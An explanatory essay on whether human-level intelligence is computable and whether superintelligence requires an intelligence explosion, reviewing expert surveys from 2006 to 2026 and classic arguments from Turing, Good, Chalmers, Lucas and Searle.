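# What AI experts believe about whether intelligence is computable and whether superintelligence needs an intelligence explosion

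## What do "computable intelligence" and "intelligence explosion" mean?

Forecasts about advanced artificial intelligence often rely on two claims that not all experts accept. The first is that human-level intelligence is computable, which roughly means that a computer running the right program could produce it. The second is that a human-level AI can become superintelligent only through an intelligence explosion, a loop in which AI improves AI and progress speeds up sharply. Researchers have polled AI experts about advanced AI since at least 2012, but they have mostly asked when it will arrive, and few have asked about either claim directly. Readers therefore have to infer experts' views on the claims from their answers to proxy questions (questions about something related), and those inferences are reliable only if the terms are clearly defined.

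### Computability

A function pairs each input with exactly one output. It is computable if an algorithm, meaning a finite list of exact instructions, can take any input and stop with the right output after finitely many steps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* gives the digits of pi as an example. If f(n) is the nth digit after the decimal point, then f(1) = 1, f(2) = 4 and f(5) = 9. The same algorithm can compute f(5) and f(1,000,000), though the second takes longer.

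Some functions have no algorithm at all. The standard example is the halting problem. Some programs finish and others run forever, and the halting function takes a program and an input and returns "halts" or "loops" accordingly. Simply running the program does not settle the matter, because one that has been going for a week may be stuck or may only be slow. No single algorithm gives the right answer for every program, a result that goes back to the mathematician Alan Turing's work of 1936. The computer scientist and philosopher Rapaport, in *Will AI Succeed?* (2022), sketches a proof that runs roughly as follows:

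1. Suppose such an algorithm exists, and call it H.
2. Use H to build another program, D. Given the code of any program C, D runs H to find out whether C halts when C receives its own code as input. If H returns "halts", D goes into an endless loop. If H returns "loops", D stops.
3. Now give D its own code. If D halts, H must have returned "halts", in which case D loops. If D loops, H must have returned "loops", in which case D halts.
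4. Both cases are contradictions, so H cannot exist.

A programmer can still write a checker that works for one particular program. It is the general checker that is impossible.

Proofs like this need a precise notion of "algorithm", and Turing supplied one. A Turing machine is an imaginary device with an endless paper tape and a head that moves along it one square at a time, reading and writing symbols according to a fixed table of rules. The Church–Turing thesis, named after Turing and the logician Alonzo Church, is the claim that a Turing machine can carry out every "effective method". An effective method is a procedure of finitely many exact instructions that a person could in principle follow to the end with pencil and paper, without insight or ingenuity. Most logicians treat the thesis as well supported rather than proven, since "effective method" is an informal idea, though a few have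 argued that a proof is possible. The best evidence for the thesis is that every serious attempt to define "effective method" precisely has led to the same set of functions.

Turing's thesis concerns what a person can do by rote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that it leaves open whether a brain, or some physical machine unlike a Turing machine, can do something no Turing machine can. Reading the thesis as a result about minds or machines in general is a mistake common enough to have a name, the Church-Turing fallacy. In the blog post *Did I Commit the Church-Turing Fallacy?*, a contributor to a 2006 encyclopedia of the philosophy of science describes being astonished to find that their own entry on AI had used Turing's thesis to conclude that minds are computable.

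So the computability of intelligence needs its own argument. Rapaport considers an aspect of cognition computable if someone could write a program whose inputs and outputs match those of a person exercising it. By this definition, human thought might be computable even if the brain itself doesn't work by computation, much as a calculator and a child with an abacus reach the same sum by different methods.

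### Five claims about machine intelligence

"Can computers be as intelligent as people?" is really several questions. Someone who says yes may be asserting any of these:

- Human-level intelligence is computable: some algorithm would produce it, however long it took to run.
- It is tractable: such an algorithm could run with a realistic amount of time, memory and energy.
- Present methods, chiefly large neural networks that learn from data, will reach it.
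- It will arrive by some stated date.
- A machine that had it would be conscious.

Perfect chess is computable but intractable. An algorithm could work through every possible move and reply, but Rapaport points out that the full tree of games would need more space and time than the universe contains. So he argues only that no known logical or mathematical reason stands in the way of AI, and he doesn't promise that it will succeed "even before the heat death of the universe." Computers still play superb chess by using shortcuts that are good enough, so even when a perfect solution is intractable, a nearly equivalent one may be tractable.

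Doubts about present methods are even weaker evidence against computability. A researcher can think neural networks are a dead end and still think intelligence is computable, because older AI, built from explicit rules and logic, also consists of algorithms. When human-level AI will arrive is also a separate question from whether intelligence is computable. The philosopher David Chalmers, for example, wrote in *The Singularity* (2010) that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, but he put its chance before 2100 at somewhat over one half.

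People most often confuse the question of whether intelligence is computable with the question of whether a computer could be conscious. The philosopher John Searle argued that a program could duplicate a speaker's behavior without understanding a word. If he is right, the machine lacks something important, but it still answers the questions. Chalmers avoids this dispute by measuring intelligence purely by behavior, and survey definitions based on tasks and jobs avoid it too.

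A forecast of human-level AI is stronger evidence about a respondent's view of computability than an answer of "never" is. A respondent who expects a digital computer to match people by 2060 has accepted that human-level intelligence is both computable and tractable. One who answers "never" may think it is computable but expect cost, war, regulation or plain difficulty to prevent it. Even a positive forecast is not proof of belief in computability, because someone could expect AI that doesn't rely on computation alone. The physicist Roger Penrose holds that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm captures, and Chalmers notes that engineers might in principle build a device that exploits those same processes. Few survey respondents are likely to have such a device in mind, so a positive forecast is still decent evidence that they believe intelligence is computable.

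### AGI, HLMI and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across nearly all cognitive tasks, though some surveys define it less strictly. Imagining the Digital Future, a research center at Elon University, canvassed experts in the fall of 2023, and its *Thoughts on artificial general intelligence* describes AGI as AI that "can apply knowledge across a wide range of tasks and domains." It adds that AGI is expected to mimic human learning and reasoning, but it gives no clear threshold for what counts as AGI. Two respondents could therefore agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether AGI exists.

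High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is a more demanding term from AI Impacts, a research group that surveys machine learning researchers. In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) and its successors, HLMI exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A machine that matched a good lawyer but cost ten times as much would count toward AGI but not HLMI. A later questionnaire, AI Impacts (2022), also covers "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. Respondents may treat tasks and occupations differently, even though the two sound nearly interchangeable.

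The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. MIT Technology Review (2016) reported a poll of 193 fellows of the main American AI society that used his earlier wording, "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". That wording sets a higher bar than HLMI, which only has to beat human workers. Chalmers distinguishes three levels: "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. Press reports tend to blur these distinctions. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* introduces "superintelligence or AGI" as a single future system, which leaves out the question of how one would lead to the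 other.

### Good's argument

The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to a statistician. I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reasoned in steps that are easy to lay out:

1. Define an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
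3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. People designed the ultraintelligent machine. It can therefore design something better than itself, and the same goes for each machine after it.
5. The result is an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.

Step 4 is only implicit in Good's passage, and Chalmers spells it out. He also names the assumption that does most of the work, the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. It could fail. Intelligence may have a ceiling, or cleverer systems may not be better designers, or returns may shrink. In his example of shrinking returns, a 10% gain in intelligence yields 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Compounded forever, those gains come to about 21%. Ten percent every generation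 would instead multiply intelligence a hundredfold in 49 generations. (Intelligence has no agreed unit, and Chalmers concedes that on some scales the argument would fail, so the figures only illustrate the logic.)

Good's reasoning also doesn't establish how quickly machines would improve. Chalmers argues that the improvement would be fast by adding a premise, that machines smarter than people will run on hardware much faster than brains. He separates the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", in which faster computers design still faster computers. If the first doubling of speed took two years and each later doubling took half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings would fit within four years, provided physics allowed it.

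This is where ordinary recursive self-improvement parts company with an explosion. Recursive self-improvement is AI helping to build better AI, which then helps to build still better AI. A company whose coding model saves its engineers a fifth of their time, and which spends that time on the next model, already has it. An explosion requires the loop to make progress accelerate sharply. Take 10% a generation again, with every generation lasting two years. That loop is recursive and never runs dry, and it needs 98 years to reach a hundredfold gain. Let the generations shorten by half each time and it needs less than four. (Why researchers disagree about which of these is closer to the truth is a question about how hard each further improvement becomes.)

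### Possible, likely, sufficient, necessary

People who discuss intelligence explosions may be defending any of four claims: that an explosion is possible, that it is likely, that starting one is sufficient to reach superintelligence, and that one is necessary to get from AGI to superintelligence.

Good's argument, if it works, shows that an intelligence explosion is sufficient for superintelligence. Read literally, it counts against the claim that an explosion is necessary. His ultraintelligent machine already surpasses everyone at everything, which makes it superintelligent by Bostrom's definition, and in his account people build the first one before the explosion begins. Chalmers starts with a machine only somewhat smarter than the smartest human, so in his version the explosion does take AI from there to superintelligence. But his argument doesn't show that an explosion is the only way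 to get there.

The table takes AGI as given and sorts what could happen next.

| | Superintelligence arrives | Superintelligence never arrives |
|---|---|---|
| **Explosion** | Self-improvement accelerates and takes AI far past people | Self-improvement accelerates, then hits a ceiling too low for superintelligence |
| **No explosion** | **Empty if the necessity claim is true.** Otherwise, steady gains add up over decades | AI stays somewhere near human level |

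The 98-year loop belongs in the lower left cell, and anyone who thinks it could happen rejects the necessity claim. The sufficiency claim, that every explosion ends in superintelligence, requires the upper right cell to be empty.

A survey question about the probability of an explosion covers only the top row. Suppose two respondents both say 30%. The first puts the remaining 70% on AI stalling near human level, while the second puts 60% on slow superintelligence and 10% on a stall. They give the same answer but disagree about whether superintelligence needs an explosion. Even a question about the lower left cell, slow superintelligence, could mislead, because necessity is a claim about what can happen. Someone who is nearly sure an explosion will come first would give slow superintelligence a tiny probability without thinking it impossible.

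The definition of "explosion" matters just as much. Muehlhauser (2012), replying to a critic, requires only that a program improve itself until it vastly outperforms humans, so the 98-year loop also counts as an explosion. This makes the claim that superintelligence needs an explosion far easier to accept than the bolder claim under the stricter definition, which requires sharp acceleration. The only remaining counterexamples are cases where something other than self-improvement, such as human researchers, produces superintelligence.

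The same polls cover computability and intelligence explosions because computability affects whether computers can reach superintelligence at all, and the need for an explosion affects how they would get there and how much warning people would have. That warning would be most of a century in the steady loop above and under four years in the accelerating one. In its 2022 questionnaire, AI Impacts put a block of questions headed "Intelligence explosion" directly after those on full automation of labor.

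## Do AI experts think human-level intelligence is computable?

Most AI experts probably think human-level intelligence is computable, but no published survey appears to have asked them directly whether some algorithm, given as much time and memory as it needs, could match a human mind. A few polls about when human-level AI will arrive have let people answer "never". In the three most relevant polls, between 4% and 41% of respondents said "never" or something like it. Those shares are the best evidence available on how many experts reject computability, but they are probably too high, because people can say "never" for reasons unrelated to computability.

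The gap is a little odd, because the question is central to the field. Rapaport would define AI as the branch of computer science that investigates whether, and how far, cognition is computable. That may explain the gap. People who spend a career getting computers to do what minds do already assume that computers can do a good deal of it, and the designers of a short questionnaire may prefer to use their space on dates. AI Impacts expected its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* to take about 15 minutes, and some of the follow-up questions included the instruction "Assume that HLMI will exist at some point", so anyone who thought HLMI was impossible had to set that view aside to answer them.

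A few experts have volunteered a view in comment boxes. PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments* collects remarks from people who answered a poll by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. One of them, the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers, wrote that computational modeling of the mind is "still promising after approximately 60 years", but he also mentioned "unknown unknowns". He was hopeful about a research program, which is weaker than believing that it must succeed. More systematic evidence of experts' views can only be inferred from their forecasts.

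### What a forecast implies

Since a computer that runs AGI must be running an algorithm for it, anyone whose probabilities are consistent must satisfy

P(intelligence is computable) ≥ P(AGI exists by year T)

for every year T. A researcher who gives AGI a 50% chance by 2060 can't give computability less than 50%. She could easily give it 95%. The extra 45 points would cover the cases in which a suitable algorithm exists but nobody has found it by 2060, or nobody can afford to run it. (A device built on Penrose's non-computable physics would be an exception.)

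A researcher who expects AGI must also think that intelligence is computable, but a researcher who is sure that intelligence is computable can still give AGI almost no chance by 2060, or by the year 3000.

The same reasoning limits how many respondents could accept or reject computability. Those who reject it should all answer "never", and so will some who accept it. The share who give a date is therefore a minimum for the share who accept computability, and the share who answer "never" is a maximum for the share who reject it. The maximum fails if the poll offers "don't know", since some who reject computability may choose that instead.

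### Three polls with a "never" option

The highest share of "never" answers comes from the oldest poll, which is also the worst documented. In 2006, Dartmouth College hosted AI@50, a conference marking 50 years since the workshop that gave the field its name. In what looks like an informal poll, the organizers asked participants, "when will computers be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence?" According to AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey*, 41% said never and another 41% said it would take more than 50 years.

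That wording echoes the proposal for the original workshop, which conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Of all the questions in these polls, this one is the closest to being about computability. But it is unclear how many people the 41% represents, because AI Impacts could not find out how many attended the conference or voted, and the web page with the results is no longer accessible. Muehlhauser thinks many of the voters were probably college students, and that some may have taken the question to be partly about machine consciousness. The phrase "every aspect" is also very demanding. Someone who expected computers to surpass people at law, physics and engineering, but never to have quite a human sense of humor, would have had to answer "never".

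Ten years later Oren Etzioni, the chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, polled a much better-defined group. In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main American AI society, sent his anonymous survey to 193 of its fellows, who have long records of significant contributions to the field. The survey consisted of Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and one question, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that 80 fellows replied, a response rate of 41%. None expected superintelligence within ten years. Six chose 10 to 25 years, 54 chose more than 25 years, and 20, or 25%, chose "never".

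The remaining 60 fellows all expected machines to become much smarter than the best human brains, so presumably at least 75% of those who replied thought human-level intelligence was computable. Some of the 20 who said "never" may have thought so too, because Etzioni had asked about intelligence far above human level. A fellow could be certain that a computer will one day match a good scientist and still doubt that anything will be much better than the best people "in practically every field".

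Etzioni's third category also covers every date from 2042 onward. He used his results in an article arguing that most experts don't see AI as much of a threat. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, was one of the fellows who chose "more than 25 years", and he and Allan Dafoe replied with an article arguing that experts are indeed worried. So at least in Russell's case, choosing a distant date didn't mean he thought superintelligence was fanciful.

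The most recent survey cited here also found the lowest share of researchers who think AGI cannot be achieved. Cybernews, an online publication about security and technology, surveyed 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. All had published or contributed to papers on AI or machine learning, including preprints. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was originally trained for. According to *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a report by the Romanian technology site Playtech, 3.9% of the researchers (four people) said that such a system cannot be achieved.

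By contrast, 22.3% said AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five years. Together these groups make up 68 of the 103 respondents, so about two thirds of the sample thought AGI was possible and either here or close. The other 30% or so presumably gave later dates or were unsure. If some were unsure, the share who reject computability could be somewhat higher than 3.9%. The definition of AGI probably helped keep that share low, since "a wide range" of tasks is much easier to satisfy than "every aspect of human intelligence" or the "every task" in AI Impacts' definition of HLMI.

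| Year | Who answered | Question | Share denying it will or can happen | What the answers imply about computability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | AI@50 participants; number unknown, probably many students | "when will computers be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence?" | 41% | At most 41% rejected it, and some of them may have been thinking of consciousness |
| 2016 | 80 of 193 AAAI fellows | "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" | 25% (20 people) | At least 75% accepted it; a "never" may apply only to superhuman AI |
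| 2026 | 103 authors of AI papers (Cybernews) | When AGI will arrive; press accounts give the answers without the exact wording | 3.9% (4 people) | At least 66% accepted it; the rest includes later dates and perhaps "don't know" |

The three polls asked different people about different things, so the fourth column is weak evidence that disbelief has collapsed over twenty years. Some decline is plausible, given how much more computers can do now. But Müller and Bostrom's poll of 2012 and 2013 doesn't fit a steady decline. It asked by what year respondents would put the chance of HLMI at 10%, 50% and 90%, and PT-AI reports that 1.2%, 4.1% and 16.5% respectively answered "never". So only 4.1% of a sample of 170 thought HLMI would always be less likely than not, several years before a quarter of Etzioni's fellows said "never".

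Survey results also depend on who is asked. James Barrat and Ben Goertzel emailed a short survey to people who had attended AGI-11, a 2011 conference on building AGI. Few people who think AGI is impossible would attend such a conference. In AI Impacts' *AGI-11 survey*, nearly 90% of the 60 respondents expected AGI before 2100, and only about a tenth chose a later date or "never".

### What "never" can mean

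Respondents who answer "never" may think AGI is impossible, impractical or sure to be prevented, and only those who think it impossible are rejecting computability. The others may expect cost, bans or wars to stop it. They may also think that the algorithm is too complicated for people ever to find, or that investors will lose interest once cheaper, narrower systems do everything they want.

Etzioni asked when "we will achieve" superintelligence, which is a question about what people will do. A fellow could therefore reasonably have answered "never" because they expected something to prevent it, such as the collapse of civilization.

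A poll that offers "never" as a single option doesn't measure how sure respondents are. Someone who gives AGI a 40% chance of ever arriving may pick "never" because it's the likeliest single outcome, and so give the same answer as someone who sees no chance at all. Müller and Bostrom avoided this problem by asking about three probability levels. Of their 170 respondents, 28 thought the chance of HLMI would never reach 90%, but only two thought it would never reach 10%. Most of the 28 were expressing doubt, and a single "never" option could not have distinguished them from the two who came close to ruling HLMI out.

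Muehlhauser suspects that ideas about consciousness also affected the answers at AI@50. Researchers today seem less likely to bring up consciousness when asked about intelligence. For *Research Community Perspectives on “Intelligence” and Large Language Models*, Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues surveyed 303 researchers from fields including machine learning, linguistics and neuroscience about what they mean by "intelligence". They agreed most on generalization, adaptability and reasoning, all of which a machine can show in its behavior. This doesn't show that everyone leaves consciousness out, and the phrase "every aspect" strongly encourages people to include it.

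Survey designers can rule out some of these readings. AI Impacts tells respondents to "Think feasibility, not adoption", so HLMI counts as soon as it is feasible, even if the law forbids its use or customers prefer human workers. The instruction doesn't cover a ban or a war that stops the research itself. It also doesn't distinguish respondents who think HLMI is impossible from those who think it is impractical. To do that, a survey would need one question about what a program could do with unlimited time and memory and another about what people will manage to build. Only respondents who said no to the first would be rejecting computability.

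Cybernews came somewhat closer than Etzioni to asking about computability, if its option really was that AGI "cannot be achieved". But "cannot" may mean practically rather than logically impossible, and Playtech's Romanian phrase may not match the original option exactly. At most four people in the sample rejected computability.

### The AAAI panel of 2025

In a study led by AAAI's president, Francesca Rossi, between the summer of 2024 and the spring of 2025, 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. This figure is the one most likely to mislead anyone asking whether experts think human-level intelligence is computable, because the survey question covered only current approaches. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that a panel of 24 experienced researchers examined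 17 topics in AI research and surveyed 475 people.

Scaling up means training bigger models on more data with more computing power. The respondents were therefore judging one route to AGI, and Fortune (2025) reported the result in those terms. Other outlets were less careful. eWeek's *Billions of Dollars Wasted?* carried a headline according to which 76% of AI researchers consider AGI "Unrealistic". The path from the survey to that headline, and from the headline to a claim about computability, goes something like this:

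1. Scaling up current approaches is unlikely to produce AGI. (This is what respondents said.)
2. AGI is out of reach with today's models.
3. AGI is unrealistic.
4. AGI is impossible.

Each step drops a qualification. The second replaces "unlikely" with "out of reach", the third is no longer limited to today's models, and the fourth changes a claim about what is likely into one about what is possible. The text of eWeek's article mostly matches the second step, and its headline matches the third.

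The dropped words matter because a respondent can doubt that scaling will reach AGI and still believe that human-level intelligence is computable. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that scaling alone will reach AGI, a 70% chance that scaling will fail but some other kind of program would work, and a 10% chance that no program would. She would answer "unlikely" when asked about scaling and be counted in the 76%, even though she is 90% confident that human-level intelligence is computable.

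Yann LeCun, whom Fortune connected with the survey result, holds a view like this. He argues that larger language models won't lead to human-level AI, and he has spent years working on different designs that he hopes will. Rossi's position is similar. According to IBM's *Beyond big models*, she believes that if anyone ever achieves AGI, it will be by combining neural networks with structured reasoning, because networks learn statistical patterns but not the concepts behind them. Her "if" allows that AGI may never arrive, but she is criticizing the design of present systems.

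RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* reports that 84% of respondents to the panel's survey also said that neural networks alone are not enough for AGI. And 60% thought that at least half of the methods needed for human-like thinking would have to be symbolic, like the rule-based programs of older AI. Symbolic methods are also computation, so anyone who says that human-like thinking needs more of them is recommending one kind of computation over another, though someone who doubted that a computer could ever think like a human could also have answered the question hypothetically.

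The panel's researchers also listed what present systems do badly. According to The Decoder, the list includes long-term planning, continual learning, organized memory of particular events, and reasoning about causes. None of these looks uncomputable in the way the halting problem is, and there is no generally accepted proof that better programs couldn't do them well.

The panel also asked what AI research should aim for, and 77% of respondents prioritized designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly. Some skepticism is about companies' motives. Kristian Kersting, an AAAI fellow at the Technical University of Darmstadt, told Fortune that companies had "made these big investments, and they have to pay off". Someone can distrust company forecasts, dislike the race to AGI and expect scaling to fail without doubting that intelligence is computable.

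Cybernews asked the same people about both methods and possibility, which allows a rough check on this. Of the 103 researchers surveyed, 54 (52.4%) said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, and 4 (3.9%) said it can't be achieved. Even if all 4 were among the 54, 50 researchers thought present methods insufficient without ruling AGI out. If the AAAI respondents were similar, most of the 76% accept that human-level intelligence is computable.

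Respondents who think AGI needs a breakthrough don't all expect a long wait. Since 68 respondents thought AGI was here or no more than five years away and 54 thought it needed a breakthrough, at least 19 must have said both. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, a French account of the same survey, reports that a larger share, 69.6%, said superintelligence requires a breakthrough.

Twenty-three people said AGI already exists, but only 20 said current methods are sufficient to reach it, so at least three gave inconsistent answers. They may have had different systems in mind for the two questions, or they may have answered quickly.

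### Since the AAAI panel

AI Impacts ran the fourth round of its survey in December 2024, while the AAAI panel was still at work, but didn't publish it until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the analysis covers 1,580 researchers who had published in 2023 at six leading venues, including AAAI's conference. Their combined forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2042. The equivalent date was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023.

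Three quarters of AAAI's respondents said scaling was unlikely to produce AGI. At about the same time, a larger group from an overlapping community gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 18 years. The two results are compatible if many researchers expect new methods. By the inequality above, the larger group's combined forecast also implies a probability of at least 50% that human-level intelligence is computable, and a higher probability if HLMI could still arrive after 2042.

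In the same round, AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation, and the 50% date was 2098, 56 years later than the date for HLMI. Portfolio notes that the researchers aren't sure why the gap is so large, although different definitions and questions may explain part of it. If asking about occupations instead of tasks can move a date by half a century, different wording could easily change the share of respondents who answer "never" by twenty percentage points.

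In April 2025, soon after the AAAI results appeared, Tech Brew (2025) reported on an international survey in which 51% of researchers said that AI research will inevitably lead to AGI, meaning a system that performs at least as well as people at most tasks. "Inevitably" is a stronger claim than "possibly", so a researcher who thinks AGI is computable but that a ban or a lack of money might stop it should disagree. The 51% is therefore another minimum for the share who think AGI is computable, and the other 49% don't necessarily reject computability. The two surveys barely conflict, even though news coverage that spring could suggest that three quarters of researchers found AGI unrealistic and half found it inevitable.

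Opinion about methods may have shifted since then, but it's hard to say by how much. In October 2026, 45.6% of Cybernews's respondents said current methods are sufficient for AGI (19.4%) or might be (26.2%). At least 76% of AAAI's respondents had called scaling unlikely to work, which leaves at most 24% who had not. Part of the difference comes from the questions. A new way of training models to reason might go beyond scaling without being a fundamental breakthrough, so a researcher who expected AGI to come from such an advance would have seemed doubtful in the AAAI survey and optimistic in the Cybernews one. The surveys also differ in what counts as "current", since a method that was new in 2025 and standard by 2026 is a current approach only in the Cybernews survey.

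Public predictions have become much bolder. In November, *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported experts saying that superintelligence could arrive as soon as the following year. The experts in a news story are not a representative sample of the field, and their dates could turn out badly wrong. But a researcher who expects computers to surpass people within a year plainly believes that computers can equal them.

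## What are the arguments for and against computability?

Respondents to these polls gave dates and percentages but rarely explained them. The arguments come mostly from philosophers and computer scientists, who have debated whether machines can think since at least 1950, when Turing published replies to a list of objections. The usual argument for computability starts from physics, while the best-known objection is based on logic.

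### Simulating a brain

The most direct argument that human-level intelligence is computable treats the brain as one more physical object:

1. A person's intelligent behavior comes from physical processes in the brain and body.
2. Given enough time and memory, a Turing machine can simulate any physical process as accurately as anyone likes. (This is the premise that critics deny.)
3. So a Turing machine could simulate a brain closely enough to behave as intelligently as its owner.
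4. So human-level intelligence is computable.

Few scientists would dispute that behavior has physical causes, although Rapaport notes that the philosopher Karl Popper and the neurophysiologist John Eccles were still defending a mind separate from the brain in 1977. The simulation premise is less secure. The Church–Turing thesis doesn't establish it, because it covers only what people can do by rote. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report written mostly at Google DeepMind, relies on the same premise and calls it "a widely accepted conjecture". It names Penrose as a dissenter and adds that the new physics he proposes may concern how a quantum system settles into one definite state.

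The simulation doesn't have to predict what a particular person will do. Suppose, with figures chosen only for illustration, that a simulated copy of a woman's brain starts with an error of one part in a billion, and the error doubles every tenth of a second. After three seconds the error has grown about a billionfold, and the copy may be thinking about lunch while she is thinking about work, so it is useless for predicting her next sentence. But her own brain would have drifted just as far if a few molecules had started in different places, and she would have been no less intelligent.

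In a draft book that Rapaport discusses, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith object that the brain is a complex system, in which the parts change how they interact and the interactions change the parts. They argue that nobody can model such a system accurately enough for engineering. Rapaport replies that a method may exist even if nobody knows of one, and that a program might be intelligent without modeling a brain. He also points out that the experts on complex systems whom Landgrebe and Smith cite describe those systems as "algorithmic".

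The argument doesn't address how much computation intelligence would take. Genewein and colleagues say a full simulation of a human brain may or may not be possible even for a superintelligence, because the known limits of physics and computing don't settle the question.

### Does the lack of a disproof count as evidence?

Rapaport argues, without appealing to physics, that only a mathematical or logical proof could show that cognition is uncomputable, because computability is a mathematical notion. Failing to write a program for cognition isn't enough, since someone else may write it later. Critics need something like Turing's proof that the halting problem is uncomputable. Many people have offered such proofs for cognition, but none has won general acceptance. Rapaport concludes that there is currently no reason to believe that cognition is uncomputable, with the possible exception of conscious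 experience.

That conclusion is weaker than "cognition is computable". How far the lack of a proof supports the stronger claim depends on how likely people were to find a proof if cognition really were uncomputable. Let *c* be someone's initial probability that cognition is computable, and let *p* be the chance that, if it isn't, somebody would have proved so by now. After learning that there is no accepted proof, her probability should be

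c / (c + (1 − c)(1 − p))

If she starts at 50%, she should move to about 91% when *p* is 90%, move to 67% when *p* is 50%, and stay at 50% when *p* is zero.

Rapaport himself gives a reason to think *p* is low. "Cognition" is an informal notion, and mathematicians can't prove theorems about it until somebody makes it precise. He suggests that this may make a proof of uncomputability impossible, in which case the lack of one is very weak evidence. Critics would have to formalize some essential part of cognition and then show that no program can carry it out.

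The case against computability might also rest partly on experiments. If physicists found a process that no Turing machine could simulate, and neuroscientists found that people lose the ability to reason when that process stops, we would have good reason to doubt that human reasoning is computable. Showing that the process was uncomputable would require mathematics, but the rest of the case would come from experiments.

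The better evidence on Rapaport's side is that programs already do many things that people once thought only minds could do. He recommends testing aspects of cognition such as language, vision and reasoning one at a time. A working program proves that whatever it does is computable, because it implements an algorithm for doing it. Partial successes don't guarantee that the remaining abilities are computable, but each one leaves fewer abilities that critics can argue are not.

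### The argument from Gödel's theorem

In 1961, the philosopher John Lucas published the most famous attempt to disprove that intelligence is computable. Penrose defended a version of it in 1989. The argument uses a theorem about formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them. A program can print the theorems of such a system one after another, so a limit on formal systems is also a limit on programs that prove theorems.

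A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. The logician Kurt Gödel showed that for any consistent system that includes basic arithmetic, there is a true statement it cannot prove. He constructed a sentence, G, that amounts to "G has no proof in this system." If the system proved G, it could also prove that G has a proof, which contradicts G, so the system would be inconsistent. So if the system is consistent, G has no proof, which makes G true.

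Lucas's argument then goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose that a program could match a mathematician's ability. Then some formal system F proves exactly the theorems that she can establish.
2. F is consistent and includes basic arithmetic, so it can't prove its own sentence G.
3. The mathematician follows Gödel's reasoning and sees that G is true.
4. She has now established something that F can't prove, which contradicts the supposition. So no program can match her.

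The standard reply is that she hasn't seen that G is true. Gödel's reasoning shows only that if F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove that conditional too. To conclude that G is true, she must know that F is consistent. But F stands for her own mathematical reasoning, so she would have to know that her reasoning can never lead to a contradiction. Gödel also proved that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. Unless people have some special way of knowing that they are consistent, the mathematician and the program are in the same position.

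There is little reason to think people have it. Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, built a system meant to support arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to tell him that it contained a contradiction. A defender of Lucas can answer that mathematicians correct such errors when they find them, which is true, but being willing to correct errors isn't the same as knowing that none remain. Ten years before Lucas, Turing thought that a mathematician could answer some questions that a given machine couldn't, but that the ability to find entirely new methods came with occasional mistakes.

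Rapaport adds that a second computer could prove the first computer's G, so G isn't a truth only humans can reach. He says most logicians think Lucas and Penrose are wrong.

The argument also applies only to an idealized mathematician. A real one establishes a finite number of theorems in her lifetime, and a program can reproduce any finite list by storing it. So even if Lucas were right, a machine might match every mathematician in history at the work they actually did.

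The philosopher and computer scientist Aaron Sloman has a different worry about mathematics, which concerns spatial insight. He asks how the numbers of vertices, edges and faces change when one corner is sliced off a solid with flat faces. For a cube, the cut replaces one vertex with three, leaving 10 vertices instead of 8, 15 edges instead of 12, and 7 faces instead of 6. Most people work this out by picturing the cut, and Sloman argues that digital computers can't replicate that. Rapaport replies that they don't need to, as long as a program can reach the same result another way.

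### Searle's Chinese room

Searle argues that running a program isn't enough for understanding. He imagined a person who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rule book written in English. People outside pass in a Chinese text and questions about it. The person uses the rules to choose which symbols to pass back, and these turn out to be fluent, correct answers. Searle's reasoning is that the person does just what a computer does and still doesn't understand Chinese.

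One common reply, which Searle called the Systems Reply, is that the person is only part of the system, and the person and the rule book together understand Chinese. Searle disagrees because he thinks cognition needs the causal powers of a biological brain. He wrote that a simulated brain built from millions of old beer cans, levers and windmills wouldn't really think, even if it appeared to. Rapaport objects that Searle never identifies those powers. When pressed, Searle describes them as whatever produces perception, understanding and learning, which is circular.

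This dispute does not affect computability in the sense used here, because the rule book in Searle's story is an algorithm, and following it produces answers as good as a native speaker's to every question.

Rapaport allows that conscious experience, such as what it is like to see red, may be uncomputable. But he thinks such experiences might be a feature of the material a mind runs on rather than an essential part of cognition, and nobody can observe another person's experience to check.

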